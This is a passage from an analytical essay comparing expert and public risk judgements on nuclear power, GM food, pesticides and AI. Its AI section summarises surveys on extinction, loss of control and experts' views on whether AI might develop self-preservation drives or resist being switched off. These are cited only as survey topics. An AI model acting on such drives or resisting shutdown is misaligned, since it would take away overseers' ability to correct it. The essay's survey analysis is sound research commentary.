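The public feared a huge nuclear accident above all. In *Rating the Risks*, many lay respondents expected far more deaths in a disastrous year than the Reactor Safety Study, the official US assessment, estimated for the worst credible accident. People also feared the waste. In *Perceived risk, trust, and the politics of nuclear waste*, Slovic, Flynn and Layman (1991) traced this fear to images of dread dating from the discovery of radioactivity, which nuclear weapons then linked to reality.

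Three major accidents at power plants have since tested these expectations. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, part of a reactor core melted, but studies found no clear rise in deaths. At Chernobyl in 1986, the explosion killed two workers, and radiation sickness killed 28 more people within months. About 6,000 people exposed as children or teenagers had developed thyroid cancer by 2005, and 15 of them had died. At Fukushima in 2011, nobody died of radiation sickness, but the Japanese government later attributed one worker's fatal lung cancer to radiation. The hardships of evacuation, such as interrupted medical care, killed more than 2,000 people.

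Chernobyl's eventual death toll is uncertain. A group of United Nations agencies and governments projected up to 4,000 deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people, and some estimates for all of Europe run into the tens of thousands. The totals depend on how harmful very small doses of radiation are. Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006), in *From Experts’ Beliefs to Safety Standards*, describe three models. In the threshold model, doses below a certain level are probably harmless. In the linear no-threshold model, cancers rise in proportion to the dose, however small. In the supralinear model, small doses do disproportionate harm.

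An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose 100 million people each receive an extra 0.0005 sieverts, a small fraction of the natural dose for a year, and each sievert raises the chance of a fatal cancer by 5 percentage points. The linear model then predicts

100,000,000 × 0.0005 × 0.05 = 2,500 deaths

The threshold model predicts no extra cancer deaths, and the supralinear model predicts more than 2,500. Roughly 20 million of the same people would die of cancer anyway, so nobody could tell from death records which model was right. A US National Academy of Sciences committee concluded in 2005 that the evidence for the linear model had grown stronger, but uncertainty remained.

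Nuclear power is much safer than coal, even by high estimates of Chernobyl's death toll. In 2007 Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* that coal in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and that nuclear power caused fewer than 0.1. If Chernobyl eventually killed 60,000 people, that would add about 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, because the world's reactors have generated roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours.

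The experts did less well at predicting how often accidents would happen. The US assessment put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 for each year that a reactor runs. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 years combined, so that rate implied 0.7 meltdown accidents. There had been three, counting Fukushima's three damaged reactors as one accident. If accidents were independent, the chance of three or more would have been about 4 percent. But the assessment covered only two American reactors, and Chernobyl's design was very different. Excluding Chernobyl leaves two accidents, and the chance of at least two was about 16 percent, which is compatible with the official figure but hardly confirms it. The public overestimated the deaths but had some reason to doubt the official odds.

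### Genetically modified food

Campaigners warned that GM food could cause new allergies or poison people, and that modified plants could harm wildlife. The fear of allergies had a basis. In the 1990s a seed company put a Brazil nut gene into soybeans to make better animal feed. Researchers tested the beans with blood from people allergic to Brazil nuts and found that the gene made an allergen. The company abandoned the product before selling any. Critics could see this case as proof of the danger, while many experts thought it showed that testing worked.

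Nobody has traced a confirmed illness to eating approved GM crops, which people have eaten since the mid-1990s. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies compared disease trends in North America, where people eat a lot of GM food, with those in western Europe, where they eat little. It could not link GM food to any differences in the rates of cancer, obesity, autism or several other conditions. The comparison could have missed a small effect, since the two regions also differ in diet, pollution and diagnosis, but probably not a large one.

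Experts' forecasts about farming had a more mixed record. Many GM crops tolerate the herbicide glyphosate, so farmers can spray it over a whole field. In 1997 scientists at Monsanto, which sold both the herbicide and the seeds, argued that weeds were unlikely to become widely resistant. Dozens of weed species have since developed resistance. The resistant weeds have cost farmers money, but this is a different harm from the one most shoppers feared.

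### Pesticides and food irradiation

Toxicologists assume that any substance can be harmful in a large enough dose and that a small enough dose is usually harmless. Neil and colleagues surveyed 170 US toxicologists and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon, and found that the residents tended instead to treat chemicals as either safe or dangerous. Fewer than half of the residents knew that exposure to a carcinogen does not make a person likely to get cancer. In a national sample, fewer than a quarter did.

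Researchers estimate that accidental pesticide poisoning kills about 11,000 people a year, mostly farm workers in poorer countries. There is much less evidence of harm from the residues on food that shoppers fear. Still, some concerns about low doses have gained scientific support. Several studies linked exposure to the insecticide chlorpyrifos before birth to lower intelligence scores in children.

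Many people thought irradiating food would make it radioactive, but it doesn't at the energies that processors use. In 1980 an expert committee convened by United Nations agencies judged ordinary doses safe, and no human illness from them has been confirmed. The clearest harm was to dozens of Australian cats, which became paralysed in 2008 and 2009 after eating imported pet food treated with far higher doses.

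### The four features in the dread technologies

Concern about some of these technologies largely began with specialists. In 1974, two decades before GM food reached the shops, molecular biologists asked colleagues to suspend certain gene-splicing experiments until they understood the risks. Rachel Carson, who made pesticides a public issue with *Silent Spring* (1962), was a marine biologist drawing on published research. In the early 1970s the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group founded by academics, questioned whether reactors' emergency cooling systems would work. Opposition to irradiated food came more from consumer campaigners than from specialists.

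Most specialists later came to regard nuclear power and GM food as acceptably safe, while atmospheric scientists became more certain about ozone depletion and climate change. This difference cannot explain why experts worry more than the public about some hazards and less about others, because the hazards that alarm experts more are by definition ones that experts still worry about.

All four technologies, not only nuclear power, meet the definition of invisibility. Finding a modified gene or a pesticide residue takes a laboratory test. The feared harms, such as cancer, would also mostly come years later and affect people nobody could identify in advance. Yet these technologies alarmed the public more than experts, so neither invisibility nor diffuse and delayed victims can reverse that gap alone.

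An invisible cause may even make people more suspicious. Neil and colleagues described birth defects in an area where farmers had used pesticides, and asked whether the pesticides were responsible. Laypeople tended to think so because the defects appeared after farmers used the pesticides. People can blame an invisible cause without the statistics that may be needed to trace the harm correctly.

The public has sometimes made these technologies a priority. Austrians voted in 1978 against opening a finished nuclear plant, and the European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. But people often seem to express concern when asked without treating the issue as a priority. In a 2013 Rutgers University survey, 73 percent of Americans said yes when asked directly whether GM food should be labeled, but only 7 percent mentioned genetic modification when an earlier question asked what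 was missing from food labels. Low priority is therefore also common among hazards that worry the public more than experts.

### Blame, benefits, nature and trust

If the four features cannot separate the two groups of hazards, one possible explanation is that people can blame a company or a plant for some hazards but not others. Radon comes close to a natural experiment, because the same gas can come from industrial waste or from the ground. In New Jersey in the 1980s, residents protested in large numbers over soil contaminated with old radium waste, while most people in areas with high natural radon did not test their homes.

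Differences in blame could also explain why some hazards alarm experts more than the public. No company makes a natural pandemic, and responsibility for antimicrobial resistance is spread among millions of doctors, patients and farmers. Identifiable manufacturers made the chemicals that depleted the ozone layer, and ozone depletion alarmed the public sooner than climate change, to which nearly everyone contributes. Smoking is a counterexample, since tobacco companies are easy to blame but Canadian experts rated cigarettes as riskier than the public did.

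People may also object to a risk when someone else gets the benefit. Slovic cites direct personal benefit as one reason people accept medical X-rays more readily than nuclear waste. The first widely grown GM crops mainly helped farmers and seed companies, and shoppers saw little advantage. By contrast, people with diabetes have injected insulin from engineered bacteria since 1982 with little protest. In 1996 two British supermarkets began selling a cheaper, clearly labelled paste made from GM tomatoes. It sold well until the wider controversy over GM food grew.

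The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, whose 1998 review had stressed moral values, proposed that people also dislike technologies that seem to tamper with nature. In later surveys, he predicted perceived risk better by adding questions about interference with nature to the standard psychometric list. The idea fits views on chemicals. *Intuitive Toxicology II*, by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, reports that in Canada 56 percent of the public agreed that natural chemicals are less harmful than man-made ones, compared with 9 percent of toxicologists.

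Engineered insulin is a problem for Sjöberg's theory, since it involves the same kind of tampering as GM food. People may accept tampering when it treats an illness, or object to it only in food. Radon and most pandemics come from nature, so the theory correctly predicts that they will cause less alarm than their death tolls suggest. Human emissions that alter the whole climate interfere with nature on the largest scale, so the theory alone would predict more public alarm about climate change than there has been.

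The most direct evidence of distrust in managers comes from nuclear waste. Slovic, Flynn and Layman concluded that mishandled waste from American weapons plants had created a profound distrust that nobody could remove quickly. According to Clark University, 16 experts later argued in *Science* that a White House panel on nuclear waste was concentrating on technology and neglecting public mistrust. Distrust may also have affected how the public reacted to GM food. In March 1996, after years of assurances that beef was safe, the British government announced that mad cow disease had probably infected people. GM soybeans arrived in Europe later that year, with similar assurances.

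People who cannot check an expert's claim have good reason to consider how earlier claims turned out. But people who distrust experts will worry more than the experts do about a hazard the experts call small, and less about one they call large, like the focus-group members who doubted the forecast of 10 million deaths from antimicrobial resistance. Distrust alone therefore cannot explain why the public worries more than experts about some hazards and less about others.

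### How employer and field affect expert judgement

Experts often disagreed with one another about how safe these technologies were. In *Politics and scientific expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers and found greater concern among life scientists, as well as differences between employers that did not depend on field. Scientists in universities and in state and local government were more worried about nuclear power than those working as business consultants or in federal organisations and private laboratories. Ecologists and molecular biologists have also given regulators very different advice about releasing genetically engineered organisms.

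Surveys of toxicologists help show how such differences arise. Slovic and his colleagues asked them whether an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a person's, and whether a study that finds cancer in animals makes it reasonably sure that the chemical causes cancer in people. The table shows how many agreed in the Canadian survey and in its British counterpart, which *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) reported.

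| Employer | Canada, animals in general | Canada, cancer in animals | Britain, animals in general | Britain, cancer in animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 68% | 42% | 52% | 30% |
| Government | 68% | 56% | 50% | 35% |
| University | 72% | 58% | 37% | 39% |

In general, industrial toxicologists trusted animal studies about as much as government toxicologists did, but they became much more doubtful when a study suggested that a chemical was harmful. Their agreement fell by 26 percentage points in Canada and 22 in Britain. Among university toxicologists it fell by 13 points in Canada and rose slightly in Britain. In an earlier American survey, only 22 percent of industrial toxicologists accepted that cancer in animals meant cancer in people, compared with about half of the others.

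An employer's interests could cause this pattern, and so could experience. The industrial toxicologists in Canada had done more product testing and more work with human subjects, and may have learned from it when animal results mislead. In Britain, women made up 38 percent of the university group but 23 percent of the industrial group, and women rated nearly every hazard as riskier than men did. The Canadian groups had only 37 to 60 members each, so chance could explain the differences there, but it is less likely to explain a similar pattern in all three countries.

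General attitudes also seem to influence technical judgements. The Canadian toxicologists received a table of results from four studies of an unnamed chemical in rats and mice, and judged how strong the evidence of cancer was in each. Only eight of them gave the same four answers as an official US panel. Toxicologists who saw stronger evidence of cancer also tended to see a high risk from nuclear power plants, which are unrelated to the chemical. Their rating of nuclear risk, their sex and two other answers together accounted for only about 16 percent of the variation in how they read the evidence.

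The choice of radiation standard could change US government spending by more than a trillion dollars, according to Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith. They note that many supporters of nuclear programmes think the linear model overstates the danger of low doses, while critics think it understates it. Even specialists with no stake in the industry were divided on related questions. In the British survey, 41 percent of toxicologists thought that living near the Sellafield nuclear reprocessing site was likely to harm people's health, and 38 percent disagreed.

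### How far expertise explains the gap

Nine studies led Rowe and Wright to doubt the difference between expert and lay judgement, but none of them had matched the two groups on traits such as sex, age and education. A later study of the millennium bug, which people feared would make computers fail on 1 January 2000, had the same problem. The experts were 93 percent male and mostly highly educated, while the laypeople were 63 percent male, less educated and on average ten years older. The comparison therefore could not isolate the effect of knowing about computers.

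This criticism is stronger against small gaps than large ones. The toxicologists in the Canadian survey were 77 percent male. Suppose that women are 20 percentage points more likely than men to call a hazard a high risk. A group that is 23 percent female would then give that answer about 5 points less often than a group that is half female:

(0.50 − 0.23) × 20 ≈ 5

For 36 of 38 hazards, the Canadian public was more likely than the toxicologists to call the risk high, often by a wide margin. Sex alone could not explain such wide margins, though education and political values might add to its effect.

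Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004), in *Aviation Risk Perception*, tried to remove the problem by comparing 36 experienced helicopter pilots with 28 trainees, all Turkish men who had attended the same military academy and aviation school. They rated the riskiness of 13 kinds of incident from 0 to 100. The trainees rated five kinds significantly higher than the experienced pilots did, including lightning strikes (69 versus 49). Four of these five were among the rarest incidents. The experienced pilots' ratings also matched the true relative frequencies more closely.

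So expertise can make people both calmer about rare dangers and more accurate, as defenders of nuclear power would hope. However, the experienced pilots were about 11 years older on average, and age may have affected their answers. Better judgement about which accidents are likely also doesn't necessarily make people more careful, since pilots with more flying hours chose riskier options in hypothetical scenarios. Thomson and colleagues think this may reflect overconfidence.

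The pilots had also learned under favourable conditions, because a committee investigated each accident and sent its findings to every unit. The judgement researchers George Wright and Fergus Bolger had argued that experts judge well when a task resembles their normal work and they can learn from reliable data and feedback. Nuclear engineers can study accident reports, but they have few meltdowns to learn from. Toxicologists rarely find out whether a low dose harmed anyone, and experts get no feedback on a catastrophe that has never happened.

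### The two groups of hazards compared

The table compares the reversed-gap hazards with the dread technologies. The last column adds one of the alternative explanations.

| Hazard | Specialist origin | Invisibility | Diffuse and delayed victims | Agreement without priority | Someone clear to blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Briefly | Yes |
| Climate change | Yes | Yes, in tracing harm | Yes | Yes | Partly |
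| Antimicrobial resistance | Yes | Yes | Partly | Agreement yes, priority untested | No |
| Pandemics | Partly | Between outbreaks | Between outbreaks | Between outbreaks | Usually not |
| Nuclear power | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes |
| GM food | Partly | Yes | Yes, as feared | Yes in the US, less in Europe | Yes |
| Pesticide residues | Yes | Yes | Yes, as feared | Uncertain | Yes |
| Food irradiation | Mostly not | Yes | Yes, as feared | Uncertain | Yes |

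Invisible risks and delayed harm spread across many people are at least as common among technologies the public dreads, such as nuclear power and genetically modified food, as among hazards that alarm experts more. The hazards that alarm experts more are somewhat more likely to have been first identified by specialists. The evidence is too patchy to show whether the groups differ in how often people agree that a hazard is a problem but give it low priority. The groups differ most clearly in whether people can blame someone for the hazard, with ozone depletion as the main exception.

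Blame may only look successful because there are so few cases. Suppose four of the eight hazards have some feature that is unrelated to the gap. There are 70 ways to pick four hazards from eight, and two of them match the groups exactly, so the feature has a 1 in 35 chance of separating them perfectly. A researcher who tried 20 such features would have a good chance of finding at least one that did:

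1 − (34/35)²⁰ ≈ 44%

The hazards are not independent cases, because many of the same scientists warned about both ozone depletion and climate change, and many of the same organisations campaigned against both nuclear power and GM food.

The scores also rely on hindsight. Someone who knows that GM food alarmed the public can easily name a company to blame, and might have named the oil companies just as easily if climate change had caused the same alarm. In a fairer test, people who did not know the polling results would score each hazard from documents written before the polls.

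A more serious problem, which also affects Wiener's theory, is that researchers chose the cases knowing whether experts or the public were more alarmed. The usual list of hazards that alarmed experts more consists of warnings that events largely confirmed, while expert alarms that proved overstated tend to be left out. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but famines killed far fewer. In 1976, after a new strain of swine flu killed a soldier, US health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 influenza pandemic. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came, and the vaccine caused a rare form of paralysis in some of them. Both alarms began with specialists, so a warning that starts with experts can still be wrong.

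## Whether AI experts are more worried than the public

Pollsters rarely ask experts and the public the same questions about ozone depletion or antimicrobial resistance, but they have done so several times about AI since 2024. The public is more worried than experts about AI in general, which is the usual pattern, but which group is more worried varies with the specific harm and with who counts as an expert.

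### AI in general

The largest direct comparison is the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October of that year. The experts lived in the United States and had spoken at or written papers for one of 21 AI conferences. Among the public, 51 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15 percent of the experts. The experts were also more likely to expect AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years (56 percent, compared with 17 percent of the public).

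Most of the experts were men, and men are more optimistic about AI than women, but sex doesn't explain the gap between experts and the public. Among men, 63 percent of experts and 22 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect. Among women, the figures were 36 and 12 percent.

Asking people whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI does not show how concerned they are. An expert who thinks AI is very dangerous but even more useful would answer "more excited than concerned". The experts were also hopeful for themselves, with 76 percent expecting AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24 percent of the public.

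Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, measured risk and benefit separately. They wrote 71 short scenarios about the next ten years, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Each of 1,100 German residents and 119 academic AI researchers rated 15 of them, chosen at random. Participants judged how likely each scenario was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be and how positive they felt about it overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to 100.

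| Average over all scenarios | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Personal risk | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Benefit | −5.2 | 15.3 |
| Overall value | −19.7 | −4.0 |

The experts therefore saw less risk as well as more benefit. Even so, their overall verdict on these scenarios was slightly negative.

Brauner and colleagues also asked whether the two groups weigh risk and benefit differently. For each group they fitted an equation that predicts how positively a person views AI overall (V) from that person's average ratings of risk (R) and benefit (B), with each scale running from −1 to 1:

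Experts: V = −0.101 − 0.195R + 0.623B

Public: V = −0.036 − 0.361R + 0.703B

Benefit counted for 3.2 times as much as risk among the experts and about twice as much among the public. The researchers treat this as a second source of disagreement, on top of the different ratings. But it adds almost nothing to the gap between the averages. Putting the public's average ratings into the experts' equation gives

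V = −0.101 − 0.195 × 0.347 + 0.623 × (−0.052) ≈ −0.20

which is also the public's actual average. An expert who saw as much risk and as little benefit as the public did would, on this model, view AI just as negatively. The experts' lighter weight on risk is offset by their lower starting point, −0.101 against −0.036. The disagreement is mainly about how risky and how useful AI will be.

The researchers chose their expert sample loosely. They wrote to about 450 people, including their own contacts, and used answers from 119, of whom 62 called themselves "well-informed" or less, not experts. This group was also younger than the public sample, with a median age of 36.5 compared with 51, and 78 percent of its members were men.

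A smaller survey found experts who were much more pessimistic than Pew's. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared 76 AI practitioners from universities and industry with 212 members of the public, most of them in Europe. In the 2025 survey, 46 percent of the practitioners and 83 percent of the public thought AI's current effect on society was negative. For the long term, the negative share was slightly higher among practitioners, at 51 percent, and slightly lower among the public, at 77 percent. Only 33 percent of the practitioners viewed the long-term impact favourably, while 56 percent of the Pew experts expected a positive one.

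Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a website where people answer one another's surveys, so neither group represents a wider population. How worried experts appear evidently depends a good deal on how researchers recruit them, but the public was more negative than the experts in all three surveys.

### Harms that worry experts as much or more

Experts and the public agree on a good deal despite the overall gap. In the Pew survey, 55 percent of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions by AI, and slightly more experts than members of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information. The public was far more worried about job losses, but experts were nearly twice as likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers.

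Experts in the German study rated 17 of the 71 scenarios as riskier, on average, than the public did. Most of these concerned surveillance, manipulation, crime or unfairness. The widest difference was for AI that favours certain groups of people, which experts rated at 62 and the public at 38. Experts also saw more risk in news written by AI (70 against 50) and in AI that supervises people's behaviour in public (62 against 46).

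No single reversal is reliable. Each participant rated only 15 scenarios, so about 25 experts rated each one. If ratings of a single scenario vary as much as the ratings did overall, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 26 points, larger than the widest reversal, which was 24. If every scenario really had the average ordinary gap of 15 points, about 8 of the 71 would still appear reversed by chance. The actual number was twice that, and the reversals resemble one another, so some of them are probably real.

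The clearest case of experts being more worried than the public comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute set up to put the same questions to experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute surveys them every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked for the probability that AI would cause an event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median answers of 35 percent among the public, 62 percent among experts and 70 percent among superforecasters.

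Experts, superforecasters and the public all estimated the same outcome by the same date, so their figures can be compared directly. The experts' estimate was 27 percentage points higher than the public's. Superforecasters, who have no professional tie to AI, gave an even higher estimate than the experts, which suggests that the experts were not simply exaggerating the importance of their own field.

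An event that kills 50 people has a death toll comparable to a plane crash, far below the mass death that defines catastrophic AI risk. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The table shows these results beside the two German scenarios closest to a catastrophe.

| Outcome and measure | Public | Experts | Gap | Source |
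|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in daily life: more concerned than excited | 51% | 15% | ordinary | McClain and colleagues |
| Job loss: highly concerned | 56% | 25% | ordinary | McClain and colleagues |
| Less connection between people: highly concerned | 57% | 37% | ordinary | McClain and colleagues |
| Biased decisions: highly concerned | 55% | 55% | none | McClain and colleagues |
| Inaccurate information: highly concerned | 66% | 70% | slightly reversed | McClain and colleagues |
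| Fewer jobs for truck drivers: expected | 33% | 62% | reversed | McClain and colleagues |
| 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050: median probability | 35% | 62% | reversed | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Humans lose control of AI within ten years: likelihood, −100 to 100 | 18 | −24 | ordinary | Brauner and colleagues |
| AI destroys humanity within ten years: likelihood, −100 to 100 | −20 | −76 | ordinary | Brauner and colleagues |

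This resembles the pattern in nanotechnology, where scientists were less worried than the public overall but more worried about the technical hazards they could study. AI researchers see biased models, false outputs and security failures in their work. The academics in the German study were much less likely than the public to expect a science-fiction catastrophe.

### Extinction and loss of control

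The German study is the best evidence that AI experts may be less worried than the public about human extinction, contrary to the usual assumption. The original scale had six points, from "will not happen" to "will happen". The experts' average of −76 lies between the two lowest points, while the public's −20 is the third point, just below the middle. For humans losing control of AI, the public's average was on the "will happen" side and the experts' was not.

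Some of the difference may come from the rating scale, which had no "don't know" option, so people with no idea may have picked a point near the middle. The public's ratings did span a narrower range than the experts' across the scenarios in general. Choosing the middle could account for much of the gap on extinction, but it doesn't explain the gap on loss of control well, because the public rated that scenario more likely than the average scenario while experts rated it much less likely.

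The ten-year limit also means that a researcher who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity this century, mostly after 2040, could reasonably choose "will not happen". The risk ratings for this scenario are hard to interpret too. The public rated the personal risk of AI destroying humanity at 42, well below the 67 they gave to AI supervising their private lives. Being killed is worse than being watched, so many participants presumably gave extinction a lower rating because they thought it unlikely.

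Most discussion of expert opinion on extinction relies on a different source, the surveys of published AI researchers run by the research group AI Impacts. Its *FAQ* lists four editions, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 edition, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents who had published at leading conferences and journals. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that advances in AI would lead to human extinction or to an equally permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

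The distance between those two figures shows how divided the researchers were. Half of them answered 5 percent or less, so that half averaged no more than 5. For the mean of everyone to reach 16.2, the other half must have averaged at least

2 × 16.2 − 5 = 27.4 percent

The median respondent put the risk at 5 percent, but it is misleading to attribute that estimate to AI researchers in general, because a large part of the field gave a different one.

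Public polls use a different kind of question from expert surveys. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September after a run of warnings about rogue AI agents, 73 percent of Americans were very concerned (38 percent) or somewhat concerned (35 percent) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a May and June poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct.

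The 73 percent is a share of people and the 5 percent is a probability, so comparing them can't show whether the public is more worried than the researchers. Suppose every adult in a country, researchers included, put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly 5 percent. The result of the researchers' survey would be 5 percent. In a poll asking whether extinction is likely, nobody would say yes. In a poll asking about concern, everybody might say they were concerned, because a 1 in 20 chance of extinction is a good reason for concern. The three results would look like strong disagreement, even though everyone had the same estimate of the risk.

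The questions also describe different events. The researchers' question includes permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future. "Threaten human survival" could include a terrorist using AI to design a weapon. Respondents may have had such cases in mind, since 52 percent told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so. The researchers also answered almost three years before the poll, and AI improved a great deal in that time.

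The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to a proper comparison by asking its panel about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10 percent if progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The institute's summary gives no matching estimate from the public, so it doesn't show which group thinks such a catastrophe is more likely.

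### Expecting less from the technology

People can disagree about a danger because they disagree about how soon the technology will become powerful. On average, the German experts thought the scenarios were more likely to happen within ten years than the public did. Their higher expectations did not amount to greater worry, since many of the scenarios were pleasant. The experts had much higher expectations than the public that AI would improve people's health (69 against 20), carry out medical diagnoses (79 against 47) and help people with their tasks (87 against 39).

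The public seems to have expected less than the experts did from AI as a tool, but more from AI as a kind of mind. It gave higher ratings than the experts to AI becoming more intelligent than humans (18 against −6) and to AI having its own consciousness (−11 against −52).

Beliefs about speed can produce a gap in worry even between people who agree on how dangerous a given level of AI would be. Suppose two groups both accept the LEAP experts' median estimates, a 2 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100 after slow progress and a 10 percent chance after rapid progress, and ignore anything in between. One group thinks rapid progress has a 20 percent chance and the other thinks it has a 60 percent chance. Their overall estimates are then

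0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 percent

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 percent

The second group looks almost twice as worried. The same effect could explain the LEAP result on smaller disasters, if members of the public gave a lower probability because they did not expect AI to be running much critical infrastructure. In that case, showing them what AI can already do would close the gap more than telling them more about its dangers.

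Forecasts of how fast AI will progress are easy to misreport. One LEAP question described a scenario of rapid progress and asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that it matched reality best. The average expert answered 23 percent. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's report at first presented this as a 23 percent probability of the scenario, then corrected the wording after a critic objected. These differ because an expert who is certain that progress will be slow may still expect 23 percent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

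### Safety researchers, academics and company staff

AI experts disagree with one another more than the average expert disagrees with the public. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, most of whom he found through the author list of a leading conference. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for four of the statements.

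| Statement, shortened | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Human-level AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The academics and the industry staff gave similar answers, close to the middle of the scale on the first three statements. Only the safety researchers took a clear position on all four. Across the whole sample, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent thought that people overstate those risks, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible if the risk is real but smaller than people claim.

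Field found that the answers formed two clusters. Respondents in one saw AI as a tool that people control and can switch off, while those in the other saw it as an agent that may develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. The first group tended to know less about safety research. Of all respondents, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on.

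Field suggests that unfamiliarity with such ideas leads experts to dismiss the risk, and recommends explaining the concepts better. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Or researchers may have met the arguments in some other form and found them weak. The correlation in his survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

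The sample also included too few safety researchers to represent safety researchers in general. They made up 9.3 percent of it, or at most ten people, and the averages in the table are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Most came from the same AI safety fellowship programme as Field. Only about 10 percent of the people he wrote to replied.

In other surveys, people who are more involved in AI safety also give higher estimates of the probability of disaster, which suggests that the split is real. The table includes the 2022 forecasting tournament described earlier and a survey of 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential risk research who were about to attend a conference in 2026.

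| Group | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists in the same tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by AI, no date | 5% |
| Safety and existential-risk figures, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

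These groups answered slightly different questions in different years, but wording is unlikely to explain a more than sixtyfold difference between the first row and the last. Part of the difference is probably because worried people choose to work on safety. That choice isn't evidence that they are wrong, and superforecasters have no record of accuracy on questions that run to 2100.

The same kind of selection can make members of the public look more alarmed than any of these experts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who attended a talk on the subject at Harvard University. Before the talk, the median attendee put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment between 40 and 60 percent. The question was nearly the same as the one AI Impacts had asked, but it added the condition that development would continue unimpeded.

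Whether experts are more worried than the public about extinction therefore depends on which group stands for the experts. The public gave a 5 percent chance in the institute's 2023 survey when answering in percentages. The safety group gave a higher figure, the published researchers gave about the same one and the superforecasters gave a lower one. When the public answered in the other format, it gave a chance of 1 in 15 million, and every group of experts is far more worried than that. None of these comparisons is fair, but they show that a writer could get almost any answer by choosing the experts and the format.

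There is less evidence about company staff. In the survey by McClain and colleagues, 60 percent of experts at universities had little or no confidence that US companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies. These figures measure trust, not the estimated chance of catastrophe. "Industry" includes both engineers who add a chatbot to a shopping site and the few thousand people who build the most capable models, some of whom have signed open letters about the danger.

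The LEAP experts are also a mixed group. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 who took part in one survey included 97 researchers from policy think tanks, 60 economists, 63 computer scientists and 57 people from industry. More than half therefore study the effects of AI rather than build it. That is a sensible panel for forecasting disasters, but a higher estimate from this panel than from the public does not mean that AI's developers are more worried than the public.

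Panels can also differ widely in their estimates of what seems to be the same danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a study of 272 experts who judged 24 kinds of AI risk. If current practice continues, they thought, 18 of the 24 each had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The LEAP experts gave a 62 percent chance of a disaster by 2050 and thought that, if one happened, there was a one in four chance of its happening by 2031. Multiplying these medians gives roughly 16 percent, for an event with a far lower threshold of deaths. The two results are consistent only if the 18 risks overlap heavily, so that a single disaster would count under several headings. If they were independent, the chance of at least one would exceed

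1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85 percent

### What a like-for-like study would need

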